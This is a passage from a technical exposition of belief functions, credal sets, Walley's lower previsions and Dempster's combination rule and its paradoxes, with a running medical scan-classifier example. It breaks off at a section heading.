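Benign gets 0.5 + 0.2/3 = 0.567, while malignant and artefact each get 0.3/2 + 0.2/3 = 0.217. The expected loss of sending the patient home is then 22.75, using the earlier losses of 100 if the growth is malignant and 5 if it is an artefact.

Smets supports the equal split with an example. A fair coin toss decides which of two friends will visit tonight, and you can buy only one drink. You could convert your beliefs about each friend's choice of drink into betting probabilities and then average those, or average the beliefs first and then convert. Smets requires both methods to give the same probabilities. Any mass function is a weighted average of simpler ones that each put all their mass on a single set, so this requirement lets us convert a mass function one set at a time. Smets also requires that relabelling the answers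 makes no difference, so members of the same set get equal shares, and that impossible answers get zero probability, so the set's members share all of its mass.

An equal split resembles the principle of indifference and has the same weakness. Smets describes a power-plant guard who sees two alarms that he knows nothing about. According to the manual, the first means that circuit C is in one of two states, and the second means that circuit D is in one of three. His betting probabilities are 1/2 for C's first state and 1/3 for D's first state. He then reads that these two states always occur together. Smets sees no contradiction, because the guard's belief in each state is 0, and only his bets depend on how the possibilities are divided.

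This confines the problem to decisions but does not remove it. If the guard bought a ticket on C's first state for 1/2 and sold the equivalent ticket on D's for 1/3, he would lose 1/6 for certain. Smets can rule out that pair of trades by requiring a single list, the "betting frame", for each decision, but the guard's odds still depend on which list he uses.

Shafer requires the empty set to have no mass, but Smets allows it some in his model, and the full version of his transform divides by 1 − m(∅) to compensate. Mass on the empty set can mean that the sources conflict or that the true answer isn't on the list, as would be the case with the scan of the wrong organ.

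### A bound on a probability or a measure of evidence

A belief of 0.5 in "benign" can be understood either as a generalized probability or as evidence. *Two Views of Belief* (Halpern and Fagin, 1990) draws this distinction and attributes many of the reputed problems with belief functions to confusing the two.

On the first view, the numbers are bounds. The patient has some probability of having a benign condition, and we know only that it lies between 0.5 and 0.7. This reading is always mathematically possible. If we share out each mass among the members of its set in any way, we get an ordinary probability distribution, and Bel(A) is the smallest probability that any of these distributions assigns to A. For example, malignant has probability 0 if it receives none of the masses of 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.5 if it receives all of both.

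On the second view, a mass function summarises one body of evidence, to be combined with whatever else is known. Halpern and Fagin describe evidence as something that turns one probability distribution into another. When there is a prior, Pearl multiplies each answer's prior probability by its plausibility, then rescales the results so that they total 1. Suppose 90% of the clinic's patients have benign patches, 5% malignant ones and 5% artefacts. Plausibilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 change these probabilities to about 93%, 4% and 4%. The probability of benign can exceed 0.7 because 0.7 describes only what this scan contributes. If 0.7 were an upper bound on the probability of benign given everything known, the 93% would contradict it.

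Shafer rejects the first view, and says he chose the name "belief function" to prevent it. His 0.9 is the frequency of reliable witnesses in his past experience, and none of those witnesses told him that a tree had fallen on his car. His evidence doesn't cover how often trees fall on cars, so he sees no probability for the 0.9 to bound. Smets agrees, and complains that the literature is "poisoned by a serious confusion". The first view starts from a family of distributions, but Smets starts from the belief function and reports that applying the pignistic transform to it under every possible betting frame produces the same family.

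Pearl accepts that Bel(A) measures a "probability of provability", the probability that the evidence is enough to prove A, rather than the probability that A is true. He doubts that this is what people need. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely it is that she can prove it faulty. Pearl did find a use for the probability of provability in planning a building project, where someone may ask how likely it is that the plan will have to change because no alternative is left.

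In his best example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin, so Paul reasons that his chance of winning is 1/2 whatever the sandwich is. But the belief function assigns 0 to his winning, because neither result of the toss proves that Peter is right. If Mary tells Paul what the sandwich is, the belief rises to 1/2, whichever answer she gives. Someone who acted on such beliefs would pay for information that could not matter. This happens because the masses represent the coin's fairness but not the toss's independence from the sandwich.

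Shafer replies that Pearl takes "the probability that A is true" for granted, when often no such probability exists. That answers the circuit example only where failure rates are unknown, and it doesn't help Paul, who has a probability of 1/2. Pearl also points out that the masses are unnecessary once a prior is available. Any mass function with the same three plausibilities would have given the same 93%. He would keep belief functions mainly as a convenient way for people to describe evidence before a Bayesian calculation. Pearl's argument is persuasive for the clinic that knows its malignancy rate, but not for a classifier with no credible prior.

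Beliefs should be combined and updated differently under the two views. Suppose a second witness, Sally, independently confirms Betty's story and is also 90% reliable. If belief measures evidence, the belief that a tree fell rises to 0.99, because the two reports fail to establish it only if both women are unreliable, which has a probability of 0.01. This is the simplest case of Dempster's rule. If each 0.9 is instead a correct lower bound on the same unknown probability, the two together still imply only that the probability is at least 0.9, and raising the figure to 0.99 would be a mistake. Fagin and Halpern therefore say that Dempster's rule fits poorly with the lower-bound view. Under that view, the natural way to learn a new fact is to apply Bayes' rule to every compatible distribution, which generally gives different intervals from transferring masses as Smets does.

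A designer therefore has to know how a classifier's masses arose before combining them with a laboratory report. The terminology is little help, since Denœux called Bel(A) a "degree of support" in one July 2026 lecture and a lower probability in another that month. The second term is Dempster's, and Fagin and Halpern note that his meaning is related, but not equivalent, to a bound over a family of distributions.

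## Credal sets and lower previsions

If a belief function is a set of bounds on an unknown probability, its masses are only a convenient way to describe the distributions that respect those bounds. Isaac Levi and Peter Walley didn't use masses. Levi started from the set of distributions, called the credal set, and Walley started from the prices at which someone would buy bets. Their approaches lead to almost the same mathematics, and both can express states of knowledge that no belief function can.

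### Two reasons to keep a set of distributions

Levi thinks that when the evidence doesn't settle which distribution to use, a rational person should suspend judgement between the candidates. Her credal set is the set of all permissible distributions, meaning those she may use to calculate expected values. Levi contrasts this with a "black box" view, on which she has one distribution but may not know what it is. In *Imprecise and indeterminate probabilities* (2000), he calls people who insist on a single underlying distribution strict Bayesians, and those who allow real indeterminacy quasi-Bayesians.

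Suspending judgement is different from finding two options equally good. Suppose a doctor's credal set puts the probability that a growth is malignant between 0.3 and 0.7, and she can have one of two tickets. The first pays €100 if the growth is malignant, and the second pays €100 if it is not. She prefers neither. Now add €1 to the first ticket, payable whatever the biopsy shows. If she had thought the tickets exactly equal, the extra euro would make her prefer the first. But the first ticket's expected value now lies between €31 and €71 and the second's between €30 and €70, and some distributions in her credal set still favour the second, so she still prefers neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this insensitivity to small improvements against behaviourists, who argue that indecision and indifference can't be distinguished because people must eventually choose something.

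Robust Bayesians use credal sets for a more modest reason. They accept that one distribution would be the right one, but they can't justify an exact choice, so they repeat the calculation with every distribution they consider reasonable. Suppose a shadow appears on 80% of malignant scans and 20% of the others, and the clinic's malignancy rate is somewhere between 5% and 20%. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has a 17% probability of malignancy at the lowest rate and 50% at the highest. If a biopsy is justified at both probabilities, the exact rate doesn't matter. If it is justified at only one, the analyst knows to check the malignancy rate. A robust Bayesian takes the interval from 17% to 50% to show how much the answer depends on the assumed rate, whereas for Levi the evidence may support nothing more precise than the interval.

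### A credal set from probability intervals

The simplest way to specify a credal set is to give each class an interval. If class $i$ has lower bound $l_i$ and upper bound $u_i$, the set is

$$\mathcal{M} = \Big\{p : \; l_i \le p_i \le u_i \text{ for every } i, \;\; \sum_i p_i = 1\Big\}$$

Suppose the scan classifier outputs 0.4 to 0.7 for benign, 0.2 to 0.5 for malignant and 0 to 0.2 for artefact. Any two of the probabilities determine the third, so we can draw each distribution as a point in a plane. The bounds then enclose a hexagon with these corners:

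| Benign | Malignant | Artefact | Expected loss from sending the patient home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 41 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50.5 |

The last column uses the earlier losses of 100 for a malignant growth and 5 for an artefact. An expected value is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so its lowest and highest values over the hexagon always occur at corners. Checking the six corners is therefore enough to show that the expected loss lies between 20.5 and 50.5.

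Probability intervals can be faulty in two ways. First, if the lower bounds add up to more than 1, or the upper bounds to less than 1, no distribution satisfies them and the credal set is empty. Second, a bound can be looser than the other bounds imply. For example, an upper bound of 0.6 for artefact would be too loose, because the lower bounds for benign and malignant add up to 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 for artefact. Walley interprets both faults as mistakes in betting.

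### Buying prices

In Walley's approach, the doctor's lower prevision for a gamble is the highest price below which she will always buy it, and her upper prevision is the lowest price above which she will always sell it. The theory leaves open what she does at exactly those prices, and it doesn't require a true distribution for her to be unsure about. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, credits the idea of separate buying and selling prices to C.A.B. Smith in 1961 and, independently, to Peter Williams in 1975. Wheeler's *Comment* (2021) quotes de Finetti and his fellow Bayesian Leonard Savage rejecting Smith's version as "not fit for characterizing a new, weaker kind of coherent behaviour". Williams's work went largely unnoticed until Walley built on it, according to *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015).

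Bets are also a practical way to collect judgements. A radiologist who thinks a growth is at least as likely to be benign as malignant can express this by accepting a bet that pays 1 if it is benign and costs 1 if it is malignant, without surveying a continuum of distributions. If she thinks it is at least twice as likely to be benign as malignant, she will accept the bet even when it costs 2 if the growth is malignant. Wheeler argues that people construct probability judgements as they need them rather than carrying numerical functions in their heads, so a theory should help them build a consistent model from the few judgements they have made.

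The first test of a list of prices is de Finetti's requirement that it avoid sure loss. For every finite list of gambles $f_1, \dots, f_n$, with repeats allowed, at least one outcome must leave the buyer no worse off:

$$\max_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[f_i(\omega) - \underline{P}(f_i)\big] \ge 0$$

Suppose the doctor assigns lower probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 to the three diagnoses and buys a ticket on each at that price. A ticket pays 1 if its diagnosis is correct. The three tickets cost her 1.1 in total and exactly one will pay, so she is certain to lose 0.1. No probability distribution satisfies these lower bounds, because they sum to more than 1.

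Coherence is a stricter test that requires each price to take full account of what the others imply. Suppose the upper bound for artefact is 0.6, so the doctor refuses to sell a ticket on artefact for less than 0.6. But she would buy a ticket on benign for 0.4 and one on malignant for 0.2. Together, these tickets gain her 0.4 unless the patch is an artefact, in which case she loses 0.6. Selling a ticket on artefact for 0.4 would have the same results. Her prices don't expose her to a sure loss, but they are incoherent because she refuses a trade that she has already accepted in another form.

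If the prices cover all gambles, coherence amounts to three conditions, which Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, states as follows:

$$\underline{P}(f) \ge \min f, \qquad \underline{P}(\lambda f) = \lambda \underline{P}(f) \text{ for } \lambda > 0, \qquad \underline{P}(f+g) \ge \underline{P}(f) + \underline{P}(g)$$

The last condition allows a bundle to be worth more than its parts combined. With the classifier's intervals, the doctor would pay 0.2 for a ticket on "malignant" and 0.5 for one on "not malignant", but 1 for the pair, because one of them is certain to pay out. An ordinary expected value always satisfies the condition with equality.

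Coherence does not limit how wide the intervals may be or require the prices to fit the evidence. A doctor who would pay nothing for a ticket on any uncertain event is coherent whatever she knows, so a vacuous output would be coherent even for the well-informed classifier. Miranda reports that Walley regards coherence as necessary but not sufficient for rationality.

The second condition is harder to defend for real money. It implies that anyone who accepts a bet for €10 will accept the same bet for €10 million. Miranda's running example uses a game-show contestant who has already won €50,000, so that the stakes are small compared with what he owns. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) drops the assumption, works directly with amounts of money, and accommodates the Allais paradox, a common pattern of choices between lotteries that violates expected-utility theory. Walley's condition is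 reasonable for small stakes, or for losses already measured in utility.

### Natural extension as a linear programme

The doctor's prices for a few tickets also commit her to prices for other gambles. The natural extension of her prices is the highest price for a new gamble $f$ that follows from them. If she has buying prices for $g_1, \dots, g_n$, it is

$$\underline{E}(f) = \max\Big\{\mu : \; f(\omega) - \mu \ge \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \big[g_i(\omega) - \underline{P}(g_i)\big] \text{ for every } \omega, \;\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

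The sum on the right is a bundle of bets she already accepts. If buying $f$ for $\mu$ leaves her at least as well off as that bundle in every case, she should accept that purchase too. With finitely many answers and prices, finding the largest $\mu$ is a linear programme, which means maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Standard software does this quickly.

Suppose an insurer offers a policy that pays 100 if the growth is malignant, 5 if it is an artefact and nothing if it is benign. This is exactly the loss from sending the patient home. The classifier's intervals give the doctor these buying prices for tickets that pay 1:

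- 0.4 for benign, 0.2 for malignant and 0 for artefact
- 0.3 for "not benign", 0.5 for "not malignant" and 0.8 for "not artefact".

In the best solution, she buys 95 tickets on malignant for 0.2 each and 5 on "not benign" for 0.3 each, at a total cost of 19 + 1.5 = 20.5. Together, the tickets pay 100 if the growth is malignant, 5 if it is an artefact and nothing if it is benign, just as the policy does. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 20.5 for the policy.

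To confirm that her prices imply nothing higher, we can solve the dual problem, which looks for the distribution in the credal set under which the policy is worth least:

$$\text{minimise } \; 100\,p_{\text{mal}} + 5\,p_{\text{art}} \quad \text{subject to the intervals and } \; p_{\text{ben}} + p_{\text{mal}} + p_{\text{art}} = 1$$

Replacing $p_{\text{art}}$ by $1 - p_{\text{ben}} - p_{\text{mal}}$ turns the expression into $95\,p_{\text{mal}} + 5(1 - p_{\text{ben}})$. Its minimum is again 20.5, reached when $p_{\text{mal}}$ is at its lowest value, 0.2, and $p_{\text{ben}}$ is at its highest, 0.7. Under that distribution, every bet the doctor accepts at her stated prices at least breaks even on average, but buying the policy for more than 20.5 loses money on average, so no bundle of her bets can commit her to buying it at such a price. Her selling price for the policy is the total for the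 same 100 tickets at her selling prices of 0.5 and 0.6, which is 47.5 + 3 = 50.5.

### The lower envelope theorem

The two calculations agree because of a general result, the lower envelope theorem. Let $\mathcal{M}(\underline{P})$ be the set of all distributions under which no gamble has an expected value below its buying price. Then a lower prevision avoids sure loss if and only if this set is not empty, and it is coherent if and only if, for every gamble it prices,

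$$\underline{P}(f) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}(\underline{P})} E_p(f)$$

According to Wheeler, Smith showed that every coherent lower prevision is the lower envelope of some set of distributions, and Walley strengthened this into a one-to-one correspondence between coherent lower previsions on all gambles and closed, convex credal sets. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set includes every weighted average of its members. For a finite list of answers, the theorem is essentially the duality theorem of linear programming.

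Levi, Walley and the robust Bayesian can therefore use one another's calculations while disagreeing about how to interpret them. The theorem also answers de Finetti's betting argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* describes the theorem as an exact analogue of his result with weaker premises. If people may quote separate buying and selling prices, they must bet as if they had a credal set of one or more distributions to avoid incoherence.

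De Cooman and Hermans (2008), in *Imprecise Probability Trees*, work out a case that lies between precision and ignorance. Someone will draw a ball from an urn of red, green and blue balls, and a subject is willing to pay up to 1/4 for a ticket on each colour. Natural extension gives the price of any other gamble:

$$\underline{P}(f) = \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot \frac{f(r) + f(g) + f(b)}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} \min\{f(r), f(g), f(b)\}$$

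The price is three quarters of the ordinary average plus one quarter of the worst case. The worst case would have no weight if the prices were 1/3 per colour, leaving a precise distribution, and all the weight if they were 0, giving the vacuous lower prevision.

### What the probabilities of events leave out

Lower probabilities for events do not determine the lower prevision of every gamble, whereas an ordinary distribution's probabilities determine every expected value. Suppose the radiologist adds her judgement that the scan is at least as likely to be benign as malignant. This cuts the corner (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) off the hexagon, but the class intervals don't change, because other corners still reach every bound. A program that stored only the intervals would therefore lose her judgement, which affects only some gambles. For example, before the judgement is added, the doctor would have to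 be paid 0.1 to take a bet that pays 1 if the scan is benign and costs 1 if it is malignant, but afterwards she would take the bet without payment.

The lost information also affects learning. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives the example of someone who makes three judgements about a football match: the home team is no more likely to win than not, a win is at least as likely as a draw, and a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The resulting probability intervals are 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw and 0 to 1/3 for a loss. If she then learns that the home team did not lose, her judgements imply that the probability of a win is at least 1/2, whereas the intervals alone imply only that it is at least 2/5. Walley thinks lower probabilities have received so much attention because people uncritically carry over a focus on events from ordinary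 probability theory, where the probabilities of events are enough to determine expectations.

### Events of probability zero

Lower previsions and closed convex credal sets also both fail to determine how to update on an event that had probability zero. Suppose a classifier gives "benign" a probability of exactly 1, and a biopsy then shows that the growth is not benign. Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so the credal set gives no new probability for "malignant".

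A set of desirable gambles can fill this gap, because it records which gambles a person accepts, not just the prices at which she would buy them. The set is coherent if it satisfies four conditions:

- It contains every gamble that might win and cannot lose.
- It contains no gamble that might lose and cannot win.
- It contains the sum of any two of its members.
- It contains every positive multiple of each of its members.

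If event $B$ occurs, she accepts whatever she would earlier have accepted on the condition that the bet is called off unless $B$ occurs. In symbols, with $I_B$ equal to 1 if $B$ occurs and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathcal{D}_B = \{f : I_B f \in \mathcal{D}\}$$

Two radiologists, Ann and Ben, are certain that a growth is benign rather than malignant or an artefact. They accept every gamble that gains money if the growth is benign and refuse every gamble that loses money in that case. They differ only over gambles that pay nothing if it is benign. Ann accepts such a gamble if the average of its malignant and artefact payoffs is positive. Ben uses a weighted average, with a weight of 0.9 on the malignant payoff and 0.1 on the artefact payoff. Their buying price for every gamble is its payoff if the growth is benign, so they have the same credal set. But if they learn that the growth is not benign, Ann's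 probability for malignant will be 0.5 and Ben's will be 0.9.

A classifier that never outputs a probability of zero avoids the problem, but other applications can't. Walley points out that each exact value of a continuous measurement, such as the level of a substance in the blood, usually has probability zero. He adds that a lower probability of zero is even more common, since it means only that no present evidence supports the event. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* shows that sets of probabilities correspond only to a special kind of desirability, strict desirability, and neither Ann's set nor Ben's is of that kind. According to Wheeler, newer work on lower previsions treats desirable gambles as fundamental and derives sets of distributions from them when needed.

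### Sets that are not convex

Some authors use sets of distributions that are not convex. Walley sees no behavioural significance in whether a set is convex when the set alone determines behaviour, because adding weighted averages of its members never changes its lowest or highest expected value. So the learner from the earlier toy case, who has narrowed the probability of malignancy to either 0 or 1, would bet the same way as someone who knows nothing.

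Averages can nevertheless contradict what a person knows. Suppose she knows that two tosses of a coin are independent and that its probability of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9. Averaging the two distributions equally gives each toss a 0.5 probability of heads, but it gives two heads a probability of (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41. Independent tosses would give 0.25, so the tosses aren't independent under the average. Miranda agrees that the distributions compatible with someone's beliefs often don't form a convex set. For example, if an urn holds ten balls, the probability of drawing a red one can be 0.2 or 0.3 but not 0.25. Walley himself allows that convexity can matter when someone combines the set with other sets, and it can also matter under decision rules that examine each distribution separately.

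### Where belief functions fit

Belief functions are a narrower class than credal sets, as Pearl's three-answer example showed. Another proof uses a property that all belief functions have and some credal sets lack. A lower probability is 2-monotone if, for all events $A$ and $B$,

$$\underline{P}(A \cup B) + \underline{P}(A \cap B) \ge \underline{P}(A) + \underline{P}(B)$$

Every belief function satisfies this inequality. Bel(A) + Bel(B) adds the masses of all sets inside $A$ to the masses of all sets inside $B$. Each of these sets also lies inside $A \cup B$, so Bel(A ∪ B) counts its mass once. The sum counts a set's mass twice only if the set lies inside both events, and therefore inside $A \cap B$, so Bel(A ∩ B) counts it the second time. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) defines belief functions by requiring similar inequalities for any number of events.

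Now suppose someone tosses a coin twice, and each toss is fair, but we know nothing about how the second depends on the first. In Walley's version, the person may place the coin the second time so that it matches the first result, or so that it shows the opposite. Call the probability of two heads $p$. Since each toss has a 1/2 probability of heads, the other probabilities follow:

$$P(HH) = P(TT) = p, \qquad P(HT) = P(TH) = \tfrac{1}{2} - p, \qquad 0 \le p \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

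At $p = 1/2$ the second toss always matches the first, at $p = 0$ it never does, and at $p = 1/4$ the tosses are independent. The credal set contains the distributions for all values of $p$ in the range. (Learning how the first toss landed widens the interval for heads on the second from exactly 1/2 to 0–1, an effect known as dilation.)

Let $A$ be heads on the first toss and $B$ heads on the second. Both have lower probability 1/2. The event $A \cap B$ is two heads, which has probability $p$, so its lower probability is 0. The event $A \cup B$ is at least one head, which has probability $1 - p$, so its lower probability is 1/2. The left side of the inequality is 1/2 + 0 and the right side is 1/2 + 1/2. For 2-monotonicity to hold, "at least one head" would need a lower probability of 1, although both tosses may land tails. This credal set is thus not equivalent to any belief function. Möbius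 inversion of its lower probabilities gives the set {HH, HT, TH} a mass of 1/2 − (1/2 + 1/2) = −1/2.

An engineer who still wanted to use a belief function would have to weaken some of the bounds. If its bounds are never tighter than the credal set's, Bel(A) + Bel(B) can be at most 1/2, so it might give heads on each toss a lower probability of only 1/4, although both tosses are known to be fair. The Choquet integral, a standard shortcut that calculates a lower expected value from lower probabilities alone, can also give bounds that are too wide. For the number of heads, it adds the lower probability of at least one head to that of two heads and gets 1/2, and the corresponding upper value is 3/2. The expected number of heads is exactly 1 under every distribution in the set. The same structure can arise when an engineer knows how often each of two sensors fails but not how often they fail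 together.

The main representations form a hierarchy, in which each of these rows is more general than the one above:

| Representation | What it records | Something it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Probability distribution | One probability for each answer | Complete ignorance |
| Belief function | Masses on sets of answers | Three answers, none with a probability above 1/2 |
| 2-monotone lower probability | Lower probabilities of events that satisfy the inequality | Two fair tosses with unknown dependence |
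| Coherent lower probability | The lowest probability of each event over a credal set | One answer is at least as probable as another |
| Coherent lower prevision, or closed convex credal set | A buying price for every gamble | What to believe after an event of probability zero |
| Coherent set of desirable gambles | Which gambles a person accepts | At least one of two gambles is acceptable, but not which |

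The limits of belief functions matter more often in some problems than in others. Walley notes that every coherent lower probability on a list of three answers is 2-monotone. The scan classifier's intervals even happen to give a belief function, with masses of 0.4 on benign, 0.2 on malignant, 0.2 on "benign or malignant", and 0.1 on each of the other two pairs. Exceptions to 2-monotonicity become more common with longer lists. In the football example, the lower probabilities are no longer 2-monotone if we divide draws into scoring and goalless ones and add the judgement that "scoring draw or loss" is at least as likely as a win. In Walley's experience, most coherent lower probabilities that arise in applications are not 2-monotone.

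This is an argument against using belief functions as general-purpose bounds on probability. It does not apply to Shafer, who rejects that interpretation and uses masses to describe evidence. Gong and Meng still see an advantage in belief functions because they can be pictured intuitively as random sets. But a designer who wants to report everything known about two fair tosses, and nothing more, needs a credal set or a lower prevision.

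## Combining evidence and the paradoxes of Dempster's rule

Shafer wanted to use belief functions to pool separate pieces of evidence, and Dempster's rule combines them. In the simplest case the sources agree, as the witnesses Betty and Sally did. The rule also applies when sources disagree, and most of the controversy is about its results in those cases.

### The rule and its conflict term

Take two mass functions, $m_1$ and $m_2$, on the same list of answers. The rule pairs every set $B$ from the first with every set $C$ from the second, multiplies their masses, and assigns the product to the answers that $B$ and $C$ have in common. Some pairs have nothing in common. Their products add up to the conflict, κ, which the rule discards before dividing everything else by 1 − κ:

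$$(m_1 \oplus m_2)(A) = \frac{1}{1-\kappa} \sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad \kappa = \sum_{B \cap C = \emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

The formula on the left applies to non-empty $A$, and the empty set has mass 0. Suppose the scan classifier has masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as before, and a laboratory report assigns 0.6 to malignant and 0.4 to the whole list.

| Scan classifier | Report: malignant (0.6) | Report: any of the three (0.4) |
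|---|---|---|
| benign (0.5) | conflict, 0.30 | benign, 0.20 |
| malignant or artefact (0.3) | malignant, 0.18 | malignant or artefact, 0.12 |
| any of the three (0.2) | malignant, 0.12 | any of the three, 0.08 |

The conflict is 0.30, so Dempster's rule divides the other products by 0.70. This assigns a mass of 0.43 to malignant, 0.29 to benign, 0.17 to "malignant or artefact" and 0.11 to the whole list. The interval for malignant moves from 0–0.5 to 0.43–0.71.

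Dempster's rule is commutative and associative, so the order and grouping of the sources do not affect the result. A system can therefore combine reports one at a time and discard each one after using it. A vacuous source changes nothing, and combining with a source that puts all its mass on one set amounts to conditioning on that set. If κ is 1, the rule is undefined because it would divide by zero.

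### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979 and returned to it in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In his example, two equally reliable doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, a brain tumour or concussion. The first doctor gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour. The second gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The doctors overlap only on the tumour, where the product of their values is 0.0001, so the conflict is 0.9999. The rule discards the conflict and rescales 0.0001 to 1, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very improbable.

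*An introduction to DSmT* (2009) points out that b gets a mass of 1 whatever positive masses the two doctors give it, not just 0.01.

Defenders of the rule reply that ordinary probability gives the same answer. If the doctors' evidence is independent once the diagnosis is fixed, Bayesian fusion multiplies their probabilities and divides by the prior, as Dezert and Tchamova set out in *Erratum of paper entitled On the Validity of Dempster’s Fusion Rule*:

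$$P(x \mid Z_1, Z_2) \propto \frac{P(x \mid Z_1)\,P(x \mid Z_2)}{P(x)}$$

$Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the two doctors' evidence. One doctor rules out diagnosis $a$ and the other rules out $c$, so $b$ gets all the probability under any prior that allows all three diagnoses. Even *Why Dempster’s rule doesn’t behave as Bayes rule with informative priors*, which criticizes the rule, accepts that Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule agree when all the mass is on single answers and the prior is uniform. Zadeh's example is therefore no reason to prefer ordinary probability to belief functions.

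A related defence is that the answer follows from what the doctors said. The first doctor gave concussion a plausibility of 0, which means that her evidence excludes it, and the second doctor excluded meningitis in the same way. If both are right, only the tumour is left. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory of combination, attributes this argument to Haenni and calls it erroneous. The logic seems sound if we take the zeros literally, but real doctors seldom mean them literally, and the result is extremely sensitive to them. If each doctor moves 0.0001 from her favoured diagnosis to the one she had excluded, the three diagnoses get about a third each. If each moves 0.01 instead, meningitis and concussion get 0.497 each and the tumour gets 0.005.

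The usual remedy is to discount each doctor's masses before combining them. With a discount of 0.1, the first doctor's masses become 0.891 on a, 0.009 on b and 0.1 on the whole list, and the second doctor's are the same, with c in place of a. The products are 0.0891 for a, 0.0891 for c, 0.0019 for b and 0.01 for the whole list. After rescaling, a and c have about 0.469 each, b has 0.010 and the whole list has 0.053, which is a sensible summary of two doctors who disagree. Even a discount of 0.001 would have been enough, since it brings b down to 0.057.

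*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that no theory tells the user beforehand when to trust the rule, and that discounting cannot solve every such problem in advance. Checking the conflict κ afterwards is also unreliable. Two sources that both give 0.7 to one answer and 0.3 to another agree perfectly, yet their κ is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The objection is strongest when nobody has a record of how often each source is right, because an engineer with such a record can estimate the discount before any conflict arises.

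### A second opinion that changes nothing

Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, constructed an example that works at any level of conflict. It therefore avoids a possible objection to Zadeh's example, that sources in nearly total conflict should not be combined at all. Suppose the first source puts 0.7 on a and 0.3 on "a or b", and the second puts 0.8 on c, 0.1 on "a or b" and 0.1 on the whole list. The conflict is 0.8, which leaves 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for a and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for "a or b". Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.7 and 0.3 again, so the second source has no effect on the result.

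The same thing happens for any mass $k$ below 1 that the second source puts on c, as long as the rest stays on "a or b" and the whole list. Both of those sets contain everything the first source considers possible, so combination multiplies each of the first source's masses by 1 − $k$, and rescaling divides them by 1 − $k$, which leaves them unchanged.

Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of the first source, and say that two equally reliable and informative sources should both affect the result. They reject the defence that the first source has excluded c and the second has no information about whether the answer is a or b. They argue that the first source has only part of the evidence, so its exclusion of c should be open to revision. They also argue that the theory contradicts itself, since it allows each source to exclude answers absolutely but gives no result when two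 sources exclude each other's answers.

The charge of contradiction fails because two sources that exclude each other's answers cannot both be right, and a rule that assumes they are both right can reasonably return nothing. The objection about revision is stronger, though it applies equally to Bayesian probabilities of zero. It is an argument against letting a fallible source rule out any answer completely. If we discount the first source by 0.1 and leave the second alone, the second source does affect the result, which is 0.45 for a, 0.23 for "a or b", 0.29 for c and 0.04 for the whole list.

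### Other ways to treat conflict

Many researchers have preferred to change the rule. In *The SDL Combination Rule of Evidence*, Smarandache and Dezert describe a general scheme that multiplies masses and intersects sets as in Dempster's rule, then redistributes the conflicting mass according to a set of weights. The weights can be chosen in infinitely many ways, so the scheme includes infinitely many rules.

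Smets leaves the conflict on the empty set. Yager treats conflicting testimony as no testimony and moves it to the whole list. Dubois and Prade assume that when two reports conflict, one of them is right, so they give the product to the union of the two sets. Tchamova and Dezert favour PCR5, the fifth in a series of "proportional conflict redistribution" rules, which returns each conflicting product to the two sets that produced it, in proportion to their masses. Plain averaging multiplies nothing, so no conflict arises. On Zadeh's numbers the rules give these results:

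| Rule | Resulting masses | Associative? |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | b: 1 | Yes |
| Smets | b: 0.0001; empty set: 0.9999 | Yes |
| Yager | b: 0.0001; whole list: 0.9999 | No |
| Dubois and Prade | b: 0.0001; "a or b": 0.0099; "b or c": 0.0099; "a or c": 0.9801 | No |
| Averaging | a: 0.495; b: 0.01; c: 0.495 | No |
| PCR5 | a: 0.49985; b: 0.0003; c: 0.49985 | No |

Dubois and Prade's rule arguably does best here. It gives a and c intervals from 0 to 0.99, and b an interval from 0.0001 to about 0.02, which fairly describes what the patient has learned. PCR5 gives b only 0.0003, far less than the 0.01 that each doctor gave it, although b is the only diagnosis that both consider possible. Its result otherwise looks reasonable.

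Unlike Dempster's rule, most of these rules are not associative, so the result can depend on the order in which reports are combined. Suppose three doctors report, with certainty, *a*, then *c*, then *a*. Yager's rule turns the first two reports into complete ignorance, and the third then makes *a* certain. If the two doctors who say *a* report first, *a* is certain until the third report, which leaves complete ignorance. PCR5, which Tchamova and Dezert describe as "quasi-associative", assigns 0.83 to *a* in the first order and 0.5 in the second. Averaging one report at a time gives the last report half the total weight. A system can avoid the problem by storing every report and combining them all at once, but then it must redo the calculation whenever a new one arrives.

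Smets's rule keeps associativity because it only postpones Dempster's rescaling. Anyone who rescales at the end gets certainty of b again.

### Evidence counted twice

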